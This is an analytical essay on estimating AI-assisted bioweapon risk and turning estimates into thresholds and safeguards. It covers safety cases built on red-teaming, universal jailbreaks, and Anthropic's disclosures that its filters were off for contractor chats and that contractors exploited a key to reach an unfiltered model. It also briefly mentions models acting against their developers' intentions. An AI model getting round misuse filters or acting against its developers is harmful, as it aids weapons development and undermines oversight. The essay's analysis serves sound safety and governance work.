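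Louis Anthony Cox argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (2008) that multiplying the average values of these factors gives the wrong answer when they are correlated, and that attackers create correlations on purpose. Suppose a warehouse has a guard on half of all nights, and a break-in succeeds only when the guard is away. If burglars attempt a break-in on 10% of nights, multiplying the averages gives a successful break-in on 5% of nights. But burglars who watch the building will come only when the guard is away, so they will succeed on 10% of nights.

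In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), Gerald Brown and Cox argue that even perfectly calibrated experts can mislead a defender, because attackers may know things that the experts do not. If ten methods of attack each have an independent 10% chance of working, the experts would correctly give any one method a 10% chance. But an attacker who can test all ten privately and use one that works has a 65% chance of success. AI misuse can be similar, since someone can try the same request on several AI systems and continue with whichever one answers.

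These critics recommend modelling the attacker's decision instead. In a defender-attacker model, the defender chooses how to spend a budget, expecting the attacker to see the result and pick the most damaging option left. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) adds a third stage for the defender's actions after an attack and applies the method to bioterrorism with invented data.

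A small example shows why the advice can differ. An attack on target A would kill 100 people and one on target B would kill 60, each with a 50% chance of success. Spending the whole protection budget on one target would lower the chance of a successful attack there to 10%, and spending part of it would lower the chance proportionally less. In the past, 80% of attacks were on A.

| How the defender spends the budget | Expected deaths per attack if attackers keep their habits | If attackers choose the worse outcome |
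|---|---|---|
| All on A | 14 | 30 |
| 69% on A, 31% on B | 22.5 | 22.5 |

A defender who trusts the past frequencies would spend the whole budget on protecting A and expect 14 deaths per attack. The attacker would then switch to B, and expected deaths would rise to 30. Dividing the budget so that both targets are equally unattractive to the attacker keeps expected deaths at 22.5. To do this, the defender needs to know what the attacker wants and how well protection works, but not how likely each target is to be attacked.

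But that is a lot to know. The model assumes a well-informed attacker who calculates correctly, whereas specialists told Righetti that many lone attackers are incompetent and careless. It also predicts which attack to expect once somebody has decided to attack, but not how often anyone decides to. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), by Barry Ezell and colleagues, defended a role for event trees and argued that no single method is likely to be enough. That seems the better position for AI misuse. A game-theoretic model can identify safeguards that attackers would easily get around, but a company still needs some estimate of the number of attackers to decide how much protection is worth paying for.

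Righetti's model allows for adaptation only by doubling the number of people who try, and Righetti suggests that future work should link intent to the chance of success. Easier methods could attract more attackers, while a visible safeguard might persuade some to give up or use a conventional weapon. Switching to a conventional weapon would reduce deaths from epidemics, but the model does not count deaths from the conventional attack.

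### Should such probabilities guide policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than the critics of terrorism models. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability: counting similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, deriving it from a well-tested theory, or trusting the judgement of forecasters. For human extinction caused by AI, they argue, there are no similar events and no such theory. Nor can anyone show that forecasters are good at predicting rare events, because it would take far too many cases to tell a good forecaster of one-in-a-thousand events from a bad one. They therefore regard these probabilities as opinions in the form of numbers, and think a government should not restrict people's freedom on that basis.

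They were writing about extinction, and an epidemic started by a lone attacker is a less extreme case. Natural epidemics provide evidence about severity, and trials provide some about laboratory skills. But the essay's objection applies almost fully to intent, and multiplying one unsupported number by five better-supported ones does not produce a well-supported estimate. Righetti adopts the essay's advice to explain how a forecast was reached, which is useful but does not answer the main objection.

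One argument for estimating the probability is that decisions already assume something about it. A company that releases a powerful biological assistant without safeguards is acting as if the added risk were small, and a government that bans it is acting as if the risk were large. Stating a probability exposes that assumption to criticism. This is a good reason to write the estimate down but a much weaker reason to rely on it, because making a guess explicit does not make it more accurate.

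Narayanan and Kapoor propose choosing policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. This puts them closer to the modellers than the title of their essay suggests, because testing a policy this way requires a range of estimates and a way to calculate the consequences. A model like Righetti's can be used for this even if nobody believes its central estimate.

### Conclusions that survive a tenfold error

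The simplest test is to make the estimates ten times lower and ten times higher and see which decisions change.

| | Ten times lower | Righetti's estimate | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance without new AI abilities | 0.015% | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| Yearly chance with them | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Added damage per year | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |

Cheap safeguards would be justified even if the risk estimate were far too high. A set of filters and checks that cost $100 million a year and removed half of the added risk would be worth $50 billion a year on the central estimate and $5 billion on the low one. It would still be worth more than it cost if the central estimate were a hundred times too high, which could happen if two factors were each ten times too high.

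Attackers who switch to other AI systems reduce that margin. If only one developer adopted the safeguards and most attackers switched, the safeguards might remove 2% of the added risk instead of half. The benefit would then be $2 billion on the central estimate and $200 million on the low one, but only $20 million if the central estimate were a hundred times too high. Righetti's model does not estimate how many attackers would switch, so anyone using it to justify a safeguard at a single company has to add that estimate.

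His judgement that the risk without new AI abilities is well below other public health priorities also holds if his estimate is multiplied by ten. That would be 20,000 deaths a year instead of 2,000, while malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. Using an average instead of the median would raise the figure to about 80,000, which is still much lower. But in the scenario where AI also helps find a new virus, ten times the estimate is 520,000 deaths a year, which is too close to malaria's toll to support the same judgement.

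Some errors affect the totals more than the relative increase. If Righetti overestimated intent tenfold in every group, the chances with and without AI both fall by the same factor and the increase is still about sevenfold. But the increase shrinks to less than threefold if he overestimated intent only for people without biology PhDs. The sevenfold figure therefore depends on how accurately he judged the groups relative to one another, and his reviewers disagreed even about whether a technical education makes people more or less likely to become terrorists.

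The estimates are too uncertain to justify expensive measures. A restriction that cost $30 billion a year and removed half of the added risk would be well worth it under the central estimate, which values the benefit at $50 billion, but a serious mistake under the low estimate, which values it at $5 billion. Righetti's 90% range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to almost 13% a year, so a government can't use the model to determine whether to expect an AI-assisted epidemic about once a decade or once a millennium. If a regulator set a limit of 0.5% a year, it couldn't say with any confidence whether the risk was above or below that limit.

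## How does a risk estimate become a threshold or a safeguard?

Suppose a government decides that AI may add no more than 0.1% a year to the chance of some catastrophe. A company then has to turn this risk threshold into decisions about particular systems, and Koessler and colleagues describe two ways to do it.

A company can apply a risk threshold directly. It estimates the risk from each system before release, adds safeguards if the estimate is above the threshold, and estimates again. Most industries with risk thresholds work this way. This approach is harder with AI because the estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten, and a company waiting to release a product has a reason to prefer a low estimate.

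The other way is to start with the maximum tolerated risk, before anyone has a system to release, and work backward to the level of capability that would push the risk above it. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company then mainly has to test whether its systems reach it.

In an invented example, one person every ten years attempts a certain attack, works on it for six months and has a 1% chance of success without AI. If AI raises that chance to 2%, it adds 0.1 percentage points to the annual probability of a successful attack. If that is the largest increase allowed, the capability threshold is the ability that would give this attacker a 2% chance. Experts or trials still have to establish which test score corresponds to that ability.

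Working backward still leaves uncertainty, because the calculation depends on how many people attempt the attack. But it lets specialists debate the estimate before a release depends on it. Koessler and colleagues nevertheless want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company that exceeded one might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, rather than automatically stop the release.

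### Who decides how much risk is tolerable?

A risk model can't determine whether a risk of 0.1% a year is acceptable, because that depends on how much people value the benefits of AI, what they would pay for safety and how cautious they want to be when the estimates are poor. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, agree and want the decision to be made through a democratic process. They cite American aviation, where the regulator, not the manufacturers, requires failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

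Without such a limit, companies set one implicitly whenever they choose safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence in one company's framework that the company had asked the public or regulators what level of risk they would accept. Regulators would also need help from the companies, which know what their systems can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence about attackers.

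Regulators have usually copied their limits from other industries. *Responsible Scaling*, a critique of Anthropic's original safety framework by the policy institute IAPS, recommends that AI companies also consider other industries' tolerances. But for an accident that kills 1,000 people, the tolerances Koessler and colleagues cite range from a yearly probability of one in a million to one in 100 billion.

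These numbers are also hard to interpret without knowing what they cover. One failure per billion flight hours means one failure in about 114,000 years for a single aircraft in constant flight, but one every four and a half years for a fleet of 25,000. The strictest of the limits for 1,000 deaths comes from Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels, whereas one AI system may have users all over the world. A limit on harm within 12 months of release could also miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

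Whoever sets a risk limit must also specify which scenarios count toward it. American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the previous total of 90. If it had applied the new limit to each hazard separately, the permitted risk would have more than tripled.

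Some regulators set two limits. In Britain's nuclear industry, the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In many industries, operators between two such limits must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This prevents a company from stopping just below the upper limit when further protection is cheap, but people can still dispute what counts as disproportionate.

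### Pairing a test score with a safeguard

Once a system passes the capability threshold, the company needs to know how strong the safeguards must be. Campos and colleagues propose pairing each key risk indicator, such as a test score, with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. In their fictional example, a system that scores 60% on Cybench, a hacking test, requires a specified level of security against theft. The pairing is meant to keep the yearly chance of more than $500 million in damage below 1%.

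The tolerated risk, the system's ability and the strength of the safeguards depend on one another, so fixing any two determines the third:

share of added risk that safeguards must stop = 1 − (tolerated risk ÷ added risk without safeguards)

In the invented example, the pairs look like this.

| Attacker's chance of success with the unprotected system | Risk added per year | Share that safeguards must stop |
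|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | None |
| 3% | 0.2% | 50% |
| 6% | 0.5% | 80% |
| 11% | 1% | 90% |

If the unprotected system adds a 0.5% risk a year and the government tolerates 0.1%, the safeguards must stop 80% of the added risk. If five kinds of attack each add 0.5% and share the 0.1% equally, each is allowed 0.02% and the safeguards must stop 96%. Campos and colleagues describe the tolerated risk as a budget because it has to be divided among different dangers. A developer that expects large benefits from better coding, for example, could allot more of the budget to cyber attacks and less to other dangers.

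The required strength of a safeguard is as uncertain as the risk estimate it is based on. A tenfold error in the number of attackers, which is quite possible given the uncertainty in Righetti's figures, would put the added risk at 5% or 0.05% instead of 0.5%. Safeguards would have to stop 98% of the added risk in the first case and none in the second. Testing the system cannot reveal this error, and a system can become more dangerous without changing, so Campos and colleagues recommend also tracking outside indicators, such as criminals' growing use of AI.

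Campos and colleagues want separate control indicators for theft and for misuse by ordinary users, because a filter that stops 98% of dangerous requests gives no protection against someone who steals the model and runs it without the filter. For later systems that could cause harm by themselves, they would also require positive evidence that the systems won't do so. They say a company that can't reach the required level of protection must pause development until it can. They add that few safeguards against the gravest risks exist, so in practice companies may have to limit what the system can do.

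### A safety case for misuse safeguards

Because attackers can keep trying, the share of attempts a filter blocks does not directly give the share of risk it removes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues at AISI and elsewhere, 2025) measures safeguards by how long it takes to get around them. It works through the argument a hypothetical developer could make for releasing a system that would be dangerous without safeguards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) contrasts this kind of argument with a simpler safety case, which argues that the system is not capable of doing harm.

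The developer first asks specialists to write a set of requests that represent the help an attacker would need. It then pays a red team, people who try to defeat the safeguards, to get useful answers to these requests. It records how many requests succeed over time for each member, and grades every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected system). Banning accounts during the test would slow the work, so the developer only tells members when it would have banned them and adds the resulting delay to their recorded time. A separate team measures that delay by trying to get around the identity checks.

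An uplift model turns the extra time into an estimate of risk. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year, the damage from a successful attack, how long attackers persist, and how their chance of success grows with time. The model compares a world without the assistant to one with the protected assistant:

added risk per year = attempts × damage per success × (average chance with the protected assistant − average chance without it)

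In the invented example, the attacker stops after six months. With the unprotected system, the chance of success is 6% after six months of work and, we assume, 2% after two. If getting around the safeguards takes four of the six months, the attacker has two left for the attack, and the chance of success falls to 2%. The added risk then falls from 0.5% a year to 0.1%. A red team can therefore test the requirement to stop 80% of the added risk by checking whether the safeguards delay an attacker by at least four months.

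Someone may find a faster way around the safeguards after release, so the red team keeps working and looks for methods that others have published. If the forecast risk approaches the limit, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily, then checked it with a simulation in which all the safeguards suddenly stop working. Because attacks take time to prepare, the risk in their example exceeds the limit only after three months. They do not solve the problem of attacks that take a few days, for which a one-month response would be far too slow.

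This is more useful than a promise of "strong" safeguards because it specifies what to measure, when to act and how quickly. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as one possible path, and most of the method's inputs are still hard to check. The paper describes its uplift model as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". The model assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, although a widely shared way around the safeguards might encourage more people to try. The three-month figure also depends on example inputs, so a developer would have to rerun the simulation with its own.

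The argument also depends on about ten supporting claims, including that the requests are representative, that red-team members are more skilled than the attackers, and that the system can add serious risk in only one way. If ten independent claims were each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all were true would be about 60%. For several, the only evidence offered is "expert assessment". The claim that nobody outside the company will remove the safeguards is supported by one sentence, which says that no one seems both motivated and able to do so. This is too little evidence, because removing the safeguards could make all the red team's work irrelevant.

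Touzet and colleagues point out that a safety case isn't meant to list every way a system could cause harm, so it cannot replace a broader risk model. The two complement each other if the risk model identifies the serious routes to harm and the safety case then shows how the safeguards block them.

### When attackers can use another system

Even perfect safeguards on one system cannot stop an attacker who gets the same help elsewhere. Suppose half of the attackers in the invented example can switch to an equally capable, unprotected model. Even if the first company's safeguards are perfect, AI still adds 0.25 percentage points to the annual risk, two and a half times the tolerated amount. The table compares the company's contribution with the total, assuming that every attacker who can switch does so once the first system has safeguards and that the risk without AI is 0.1%.

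| Share of the other attackers' added risk that the safeguards stop | Absolute risk | Risk added by AI | Marginal risk of this system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| 60% | 0.45% | 0.35% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| All | 0.35% | 0.25% | 0% |

Safeguards that stop 60% of attackers are enough if the 0.1% limit applies to marginal risk. If the limit applies to all the risk AI adds, no safeguard on this one system is enough, and the government would have to get the other model protected as well. If both systems stopped the same 80% of attackers, AI would add 0.1%, which is within the limit. If each system stopped 80% but their safeguards failed independently, the half of attackers who can try both would get through at least one 36% of the time, and AI would add 0.14%.

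Companies can reasonably consider marginal risk, because a costly safeguard does little for safety if attackers can easily switch to a competitor's model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, October 2025) found that at least six companies referred to competitors' models in this way in their safety frameworks. The researchers doubt that companies can make the comparison reliably. A company would have to judge how capable a competitor's system is and how well that system's safeguards work, which companies find difficult even for their own systems. Two systems with different strengths may also be more dangerous together than either one alone.

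Williams and colleagues also worry that if every developer measures its risk against the systems already available, one careless developer could give all the others grounds to weaken their safeguards at once. Risk could also rise gradually. If each new system is allowed to add 0.1% to the risk from those already available, ten releases can add 1% without any company breaking its rule. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

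European transport rules also compare new systems with existing ones, and require the new ones to be at least as safe overall. The comparison is safer to rely on in transport because a new train often replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model doesn't remove the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

A developer's marginal risk can be small even when disaster is almost certain. A discussion of the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* gives the example of three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. Together they make a disaster 99.2% likely. If any one of them stopped, the chance would still be 96%, so each could truthfully say that its marginal risk was only about three percentage points.

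Marginal risk is the right measure of what one company's safeguard achieves, but a government needs the absolute risk to decide whether the whole industry is safe enough. If the other model is open-weight and nobody can withdraw it, the government has to reduce the risk in other ways, such as making critical infrastructure harder to attack, an example AISI gives. In the invented example, a measure that halved every attacker's chance of success would reduce the absolute risk from 0.35% to 0.175%, whichever model the attackers used.

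### Deciding without a precise probability

All these calculations need an estimate of how often people attempt an attack, which for the most serious attacks is little more than a guess. Touzet and colleagues found that five other industries (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations) all combine probabilities with fixed requirements.

A fixed requirement applies no matter how likely the danger is. Ziosi and colleagues give the example that no single failure may cause loss of life. An equivalent for AI might be that no single trick may defeat every safeguard, or that no employee may copy a model without a second person's approval. A fixed requirement works best when a failure would be intolerable, or when a check takes little effort and the company has a strong reason to underestimate the risk. An inspector can confirm that two people approved a copy even if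 nobody knows how many people might try to steal the model.

Fixed requirements are harder to apply to the model itself. Engineers can often calculate what a mechanical part will do, but nobody can yet prove that a large AI model will refuse every dangerous request. At best, a red team can report that it found no way to make the model comply. Rules that prescribe particular safeguards can also keep companies using them after better ones appear, so a rule that specifies the result is better where someone can test it.

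A safety margin is extra protection in case a measurement is wrong or out of date. In the invented example, the limit allows AI to raise an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point. If AI's contribution doubles every four months and the company tests every four months, the company should act when the increase reaches half a point, because it could reach the full point before the next test. If red-team members might take twice as long as the best attackers, the safeguards should delay the red team for eight months instead of four.

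Margins work well when people know what they are measuring and roughly how wrong they could be. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that developers of frontier AI don't know the bounds they are working in. This is a serious objection to relying on margins alone, because testing early for one danger gives no protection against another that nobody has thought of. Margins also multiply, so a company that doubles each of five factors to be safe ends up with an estimate 32 times higher. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf".

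A third approach is to look for a plan that works acceptably under many assumptions, as in the tenfold test of Righetti's figures. Planners for climate change and natural disasters use a version called Robust Decision Making, which tests each option against many possible futures and several measures of success. Ziosi and colleagues say its suitability for frontier AI is largely untested.

In an invented example, filters cost $10 million a year and stop 80% of the harm. Restricting the system to approved users costs $100 million, including the benefits everyone else loses, and stops 95%. Nobody knows whether the unprotected system would cause $20 million, $200 million or $2 billion of harm a year. The table adds the cost of each option to the remaining harm.

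| Option | Low harm | Medium harm | High harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | $20 million | $200 million | $2,000 million |
| Filters | $14 million | $50 million | $410 million |
| Approved users only | $101 million | $110 million | $200 million |

Filters are better than no safeguards in all three cases. Restricting access is better than filters only if the unprotected system would cause more than $600 million of harm a year. The experts therefore only have to agree on whether the harm is above or below that figure. If half of the harm comes from attackers who can switch to an unprotected model, the figure rises to $1.2 billion.

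The company could then start with filters and prepare to restrict access if it sees signs that the harm is approaching the break-even point. This is sensible for fraud or extortion, where warning signs are likely to appear before the losses become unbearable, but much riskier for an epidemic, where the first clear sign might be the outbreak itself. Converting everything to dollars also obscures some of what is being traded off, so a real comparison should show deaths and lost medical research separately.

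This approach is most useful when estimates differ by a factor of ten or more but people know roughly what each option costs. For a frequent crime such as ransomware, an ordinary numerical limit gives clearer guidance, because people can use yearly losses to correct the estimates. If every affordable option would be disastrous under some plausible assumption, testing many assumptions won't produce a good plan, and someone with the authority still has to decide which risk to accept.

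## What do AI companies publish, and what does the law require?

For now, AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and outsiders can judge those decisions only by what the companies publish. A frontier safety framework sets out in advance which dangers a company will test for and how it will respond. A later risk report assesses how dangerous the company's systems are with their safeguards in place.

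### Scoring twelve frameworks

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

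| Area | Median score | Score for matching the best company on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The four figures in the last column average 54%, the same as the overall figure, so the four areas seem to count equally. Risk modelling is one of three topics under identifying risks, so it directly accounts for less than a quarter of the total. It also matters indirectly, because the researchers want companies to use a risk model to justify each pairing of a test score with a safeguard.

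The researchers have a stake in this standard. Malcolm Murray led SaferAI's work on quantified modelling, and Siméon Campos led the paper that supplied the framework behind the criteria. A company that prefers to manage risk without numbers will therefore lose marks partly because these researchers did the scoring. But many of the weaknesses they found would worry someone with no interest in modelling. For example, seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described in any detail an executive with special responsibility for risk. It scored 75% on that criterion, and the median score was zero.

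The companies scored lowest on finding dangers that nobody has listed yet, and most were close to zero. None reached 25% for stating how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and give no way to measure whether a system has crossed the threshold. Companies also often say they "may consider" a major step such as pausing development, without making clear who would decide. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has broken a promise like that.

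The scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do, so a company with a higher score is not necessarily safer. The scores also mainly reflect whether a commitment exists, rather than how good it is. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, so its 34% score applies to a version that is no longer in force.

A usable risk threshold would need both a size of harm and a probability, and neither OpenAI's nor Google DeepMind's definition gives the probability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For biological and chemical weapons, it measures an AI system's help against the tools people had in 2021. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 sets its first threshold for weapons of mass destruction at help that adds expected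 harm on a "severe" scale. Expected harm is the better concept for a risk model because it includes likelihood, but OpenAI's definition is easier to apply because deaths and damage can be counted.

### How Anthropic rated weapons in February

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026. It treats known chemical and biological weapons separately from novel ones that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

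For known weapons, Anthropic is mainly concerned with individuals or small groups with limited resources. Its top priority is biological agents that could cause a pandemic. Chemical attackers would probably need many smaller attacks to do comparable damage, which would give the police more chances to catch them. The report leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons because the main obstacle to making them is getting the materials, and AI helps less with that.

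Anthropic discusses likelihood only briefly. It says that terrorists have used chemical and biological weapons before, but rarely and with limited casualties, and that "preliminary analysis" suggests AI could materially increase the likelihood of such attacks. The analysis it cites is Righetti's model of lone-wolf epidemics, but Anthropic neither adopts his yearly probability nor offers its own. It argues that a pandemic would do so much damage that even a modest increase in the risk deserves high priority. That is a good reason to work on the threat, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. To argue that the risk is low, Anthropic relies on its safeguards.

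To decide which models need strong safeguards, Anthropic used the trials in which people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. People without AI scored 25% on average.

| Model | Average score with AI | Ratio to score without AI | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 | Standard |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 | Strong |
| Anthropic's threshold | 70% | 2.8 | Strong |

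Opus 4 fell short of the threshold, but the top of its range was 76%, compared with 53% for Sonnet 4, so the trial could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Giving Opus 4 the strong safeguards was therefore a sensible use of a safety margin.

Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the February report, never went through this trial. Anthropic gives strong safeguards to any model at least as capable as Opus 4, so it keeps the expensive trials for weaker models, where the result could change the decision. This saves money, but the company has no comparable measure of how dangerous its best model would be without safeguards. Under this rule, a model that only just needs strong safeguards gets the same protection as one far above the threshold, even though the calculations in the previous section showed that safeguards must stop a larger share of attackers as the unprotected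 system becomes more dangerous.

The main safeguard is a set of filters that check requests and answers as people use the model. Anthropic assumes that someone without expertise would need months of help with dozens of questions to make a biological weapon. It therefore worries most about "universal jailbreaks", tricks that get past the filters on almost any question and still produce good answers. It pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 hackers try to find one in an average month.

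In May 2025, Anthropic planned to use slower, more powerful filters to search for jailbreaks that people had already used. By the following February, it had given this lower priority because the results were not actionable enough. It also forecast in 2025 that effective, publicly known jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. By February it knew of no such jailbreak, but the jailbreaks that hackers and testers reported privately had taken longer to fix than it had hoped.

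The February report covers eight ways an attacker might get sustained help despite these measures, including using a public jailbreak, buying a secret one, abusing an exemption from the filters and stealing the model. Anthropic redacted one of the eight. The company concluded that its own contribution to catastrophic risk from known weapons was "very low but not negligible".

### One rating for two kinds of risk

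Anthropic applies this rating to both marginal and absolute risk. It defines marginal risk in the usual way, but defines absolute risk as the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This is useful for testing whether the company's practices would be good enough as a standard for everyone. It doesn't estimate the risk people actually face, which also depends on the least careful developers.

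In an invented example, ten developers all protect their systems as well as Anthropic does, and each adds 0.01% a year to the chance of a catastrophe, for a total of 0.1%. If two of them instead have no safeguards and add 0.2% each, the total rises to 0.48%, but the absolute risk as Anthropic defines it stays at 0.1%.

For novel weapons, Anthropic considers a chain of three events: a well-resourced group tries to design an unprecedented weapon, the group succeeds, and someone deploys the weapon or it escapes by accident. Anthropic calls each step plausible and the whole sequence "highly unlikely", but again gives no numbers.

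In February Anthropic had not extended its filters to cover every use involved in this threat, because doing so could block valuable medical and biological research. It based its case on the limits of its models' abilities. In the trial of written protocols for recovering a difficult virus, Anthropic would rule out a dangerous level of ability if experts using AI averaged at least 1.8 critical failures. They averaged 5.6. But the company admitted that it had not yet worked out in detail what sort of AI help would matter most, so it is hard to know whether the trial tested the right thing.

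Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as low with "substantial uncertainty", which is higher than its rating for known weapons, even though it considers novel weapons substantially harder to develop. The higher rating could be due to the greater potential damage, the uncertainty or the lack of dedicated filters, but readers can't tell which from the word "low".

### Eleven months without filters

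When Anthropic published these ratings, its filters had been off for a large group of users for about nine months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the company's disclosure of this in its August Risk Report. The users were contractors, whom Anthropic hires through outside firms to chat with its models and rate their answers. The filters did not run on any of their chats from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with the filters, until April 2026.

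About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, or roughly 2,700 each. Most of them could ask whatever they liked. The outside firms vetted them, and Anthropic says many of these firms "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", meaning people who seek known chemical or biological weapons. The problem arose because a setting meant only for internal use switched off both the filters and the records that reviewers would normally have checked. Without those records, nobody could discover the problem except by going back to the raw transcripts.

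The February report came close to covering this failure in three places. First, it discussed attackers who abuse an exemption from the filters. Apart from a product for US officials with security clearances, though, it counted only one company with up to 10,000 exemptions and a few hundred other users. There were almost five contractors for every exempt user in that count. Second, Anthropic said in a footnote that a filter failure that let harmful answers through would be worse than a universal jailbreak, and that it expected such events to be rare. Third, the report described regular tests that sent the same prompts to Anthropic's own service and to Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms to check that the filters worked equally well on all of them. The same test on the contractors' platforms would probably have exposed the problem at once. Anthropic now writes that its February assessment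 "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

This mistake is similar to the one people made with the incomplete list of reasons why a car won't start. The assessment listed eight routes around the safeguards, which looked thorough, but the one it missed was more mundane than most of those. Such an assessment can be wrong even when the filters are strong. Suppose filters stop 95% of the attackers who encounter them, but a fifth of attackers use a route where the filters are off. The filters then stop only 76% of all attackers, and paying hackers to test them doesn't close the unfiltered route.

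After learning of the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen everything people had typed on the platforms during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own staff and 378 from red-teaming contractors, whose job was to try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clear misuse, although a few conversations could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

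This is good evidence against widespread misuse, but the sample of 30 was too small. Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have got hired by one of the outside firms, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. An attacker could therefore have hidden most easily in the red-teaming transcripts. If the 30 were drawn at random from the 378 flagged transcripts, and 35 of the 378 were malicious, the sample would have missed all 35 about one time in 20. Reading the other 348 would have taken little work compared with searching 133 million exchanges. The check also depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

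Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Righetti's figures give this some support. He estimates that 0.03 STEM graduates per million attempt a lone-wolf biological attack each year. If the contractors were typical of that group, the chance that any of the 50,000 would have attempted an attack during those eleven months was about one in 700. But attackers who know that contractors have unfiltered access can apply to become contractors. The best protection was probably that no attacker knew about the access, and a company can't count on that if there is another gap.

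The point about short conversations depends on the earlier assumption that an attacker needs months of help. The blogger thezvi (2026) doubts that assumption in *Anthropic Risk Report*, because someone stuck on a single problem could get past it with a single answer.

A second failure also involved contractors. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few of them had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The route was open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and, according to thezvi, checked the logs and judged the risk low.

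Anthropic has raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low, and thezvi summarises its August rating for biological weapons as low but not negligible. The Next Web notes that companies rarely correct a previous safety report like this. Anthropic also writes that the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems remain undetected. That seems right, and it should affect the rating of every threat where the case for low risk depends on a safeguard working everywhere.

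### How low is "low"?

The change from "very low" to "low" shows the direction of the correction but not its size. These terms have no strict definition, as thezvi points out, so the risk could have doubled or risen a hundredfold.

A rating like this can also change without a new estimate of the risk. In August, Anthropic also raised its rating for models acting against their developers' intentions from "very low" to "low", for unrelated reasons. According to The Next Web, the company thought its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating but raised the rating to allow for more uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests. Senior staff disagreed about the decision. In two copies of Anthropic's June 2026 report on its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, otherwise identical passages give the overall risk of models acting this way as "very low" in one copy and "low" in the other.

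Numerical estimates help show where people disagree. In August, Anthropic gave numerical ranges for novel weapons, according to thezvi. The first three rows of the table show these ranges, and the fourth shows their product.

| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| A particular group tries to make such a weapon | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Someone uses or accidentally releases the weapon within a decade | 5% | 20% |
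| All three, for one group | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Anthropic's total per decade | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |

thezvi asks how many such groups Anthropic had in mind. The company seems to have assumed about ten, because its low and high totals are each ten times the product. If the true number were 30, the high estimate would rise from 2% to about 6% per decade.

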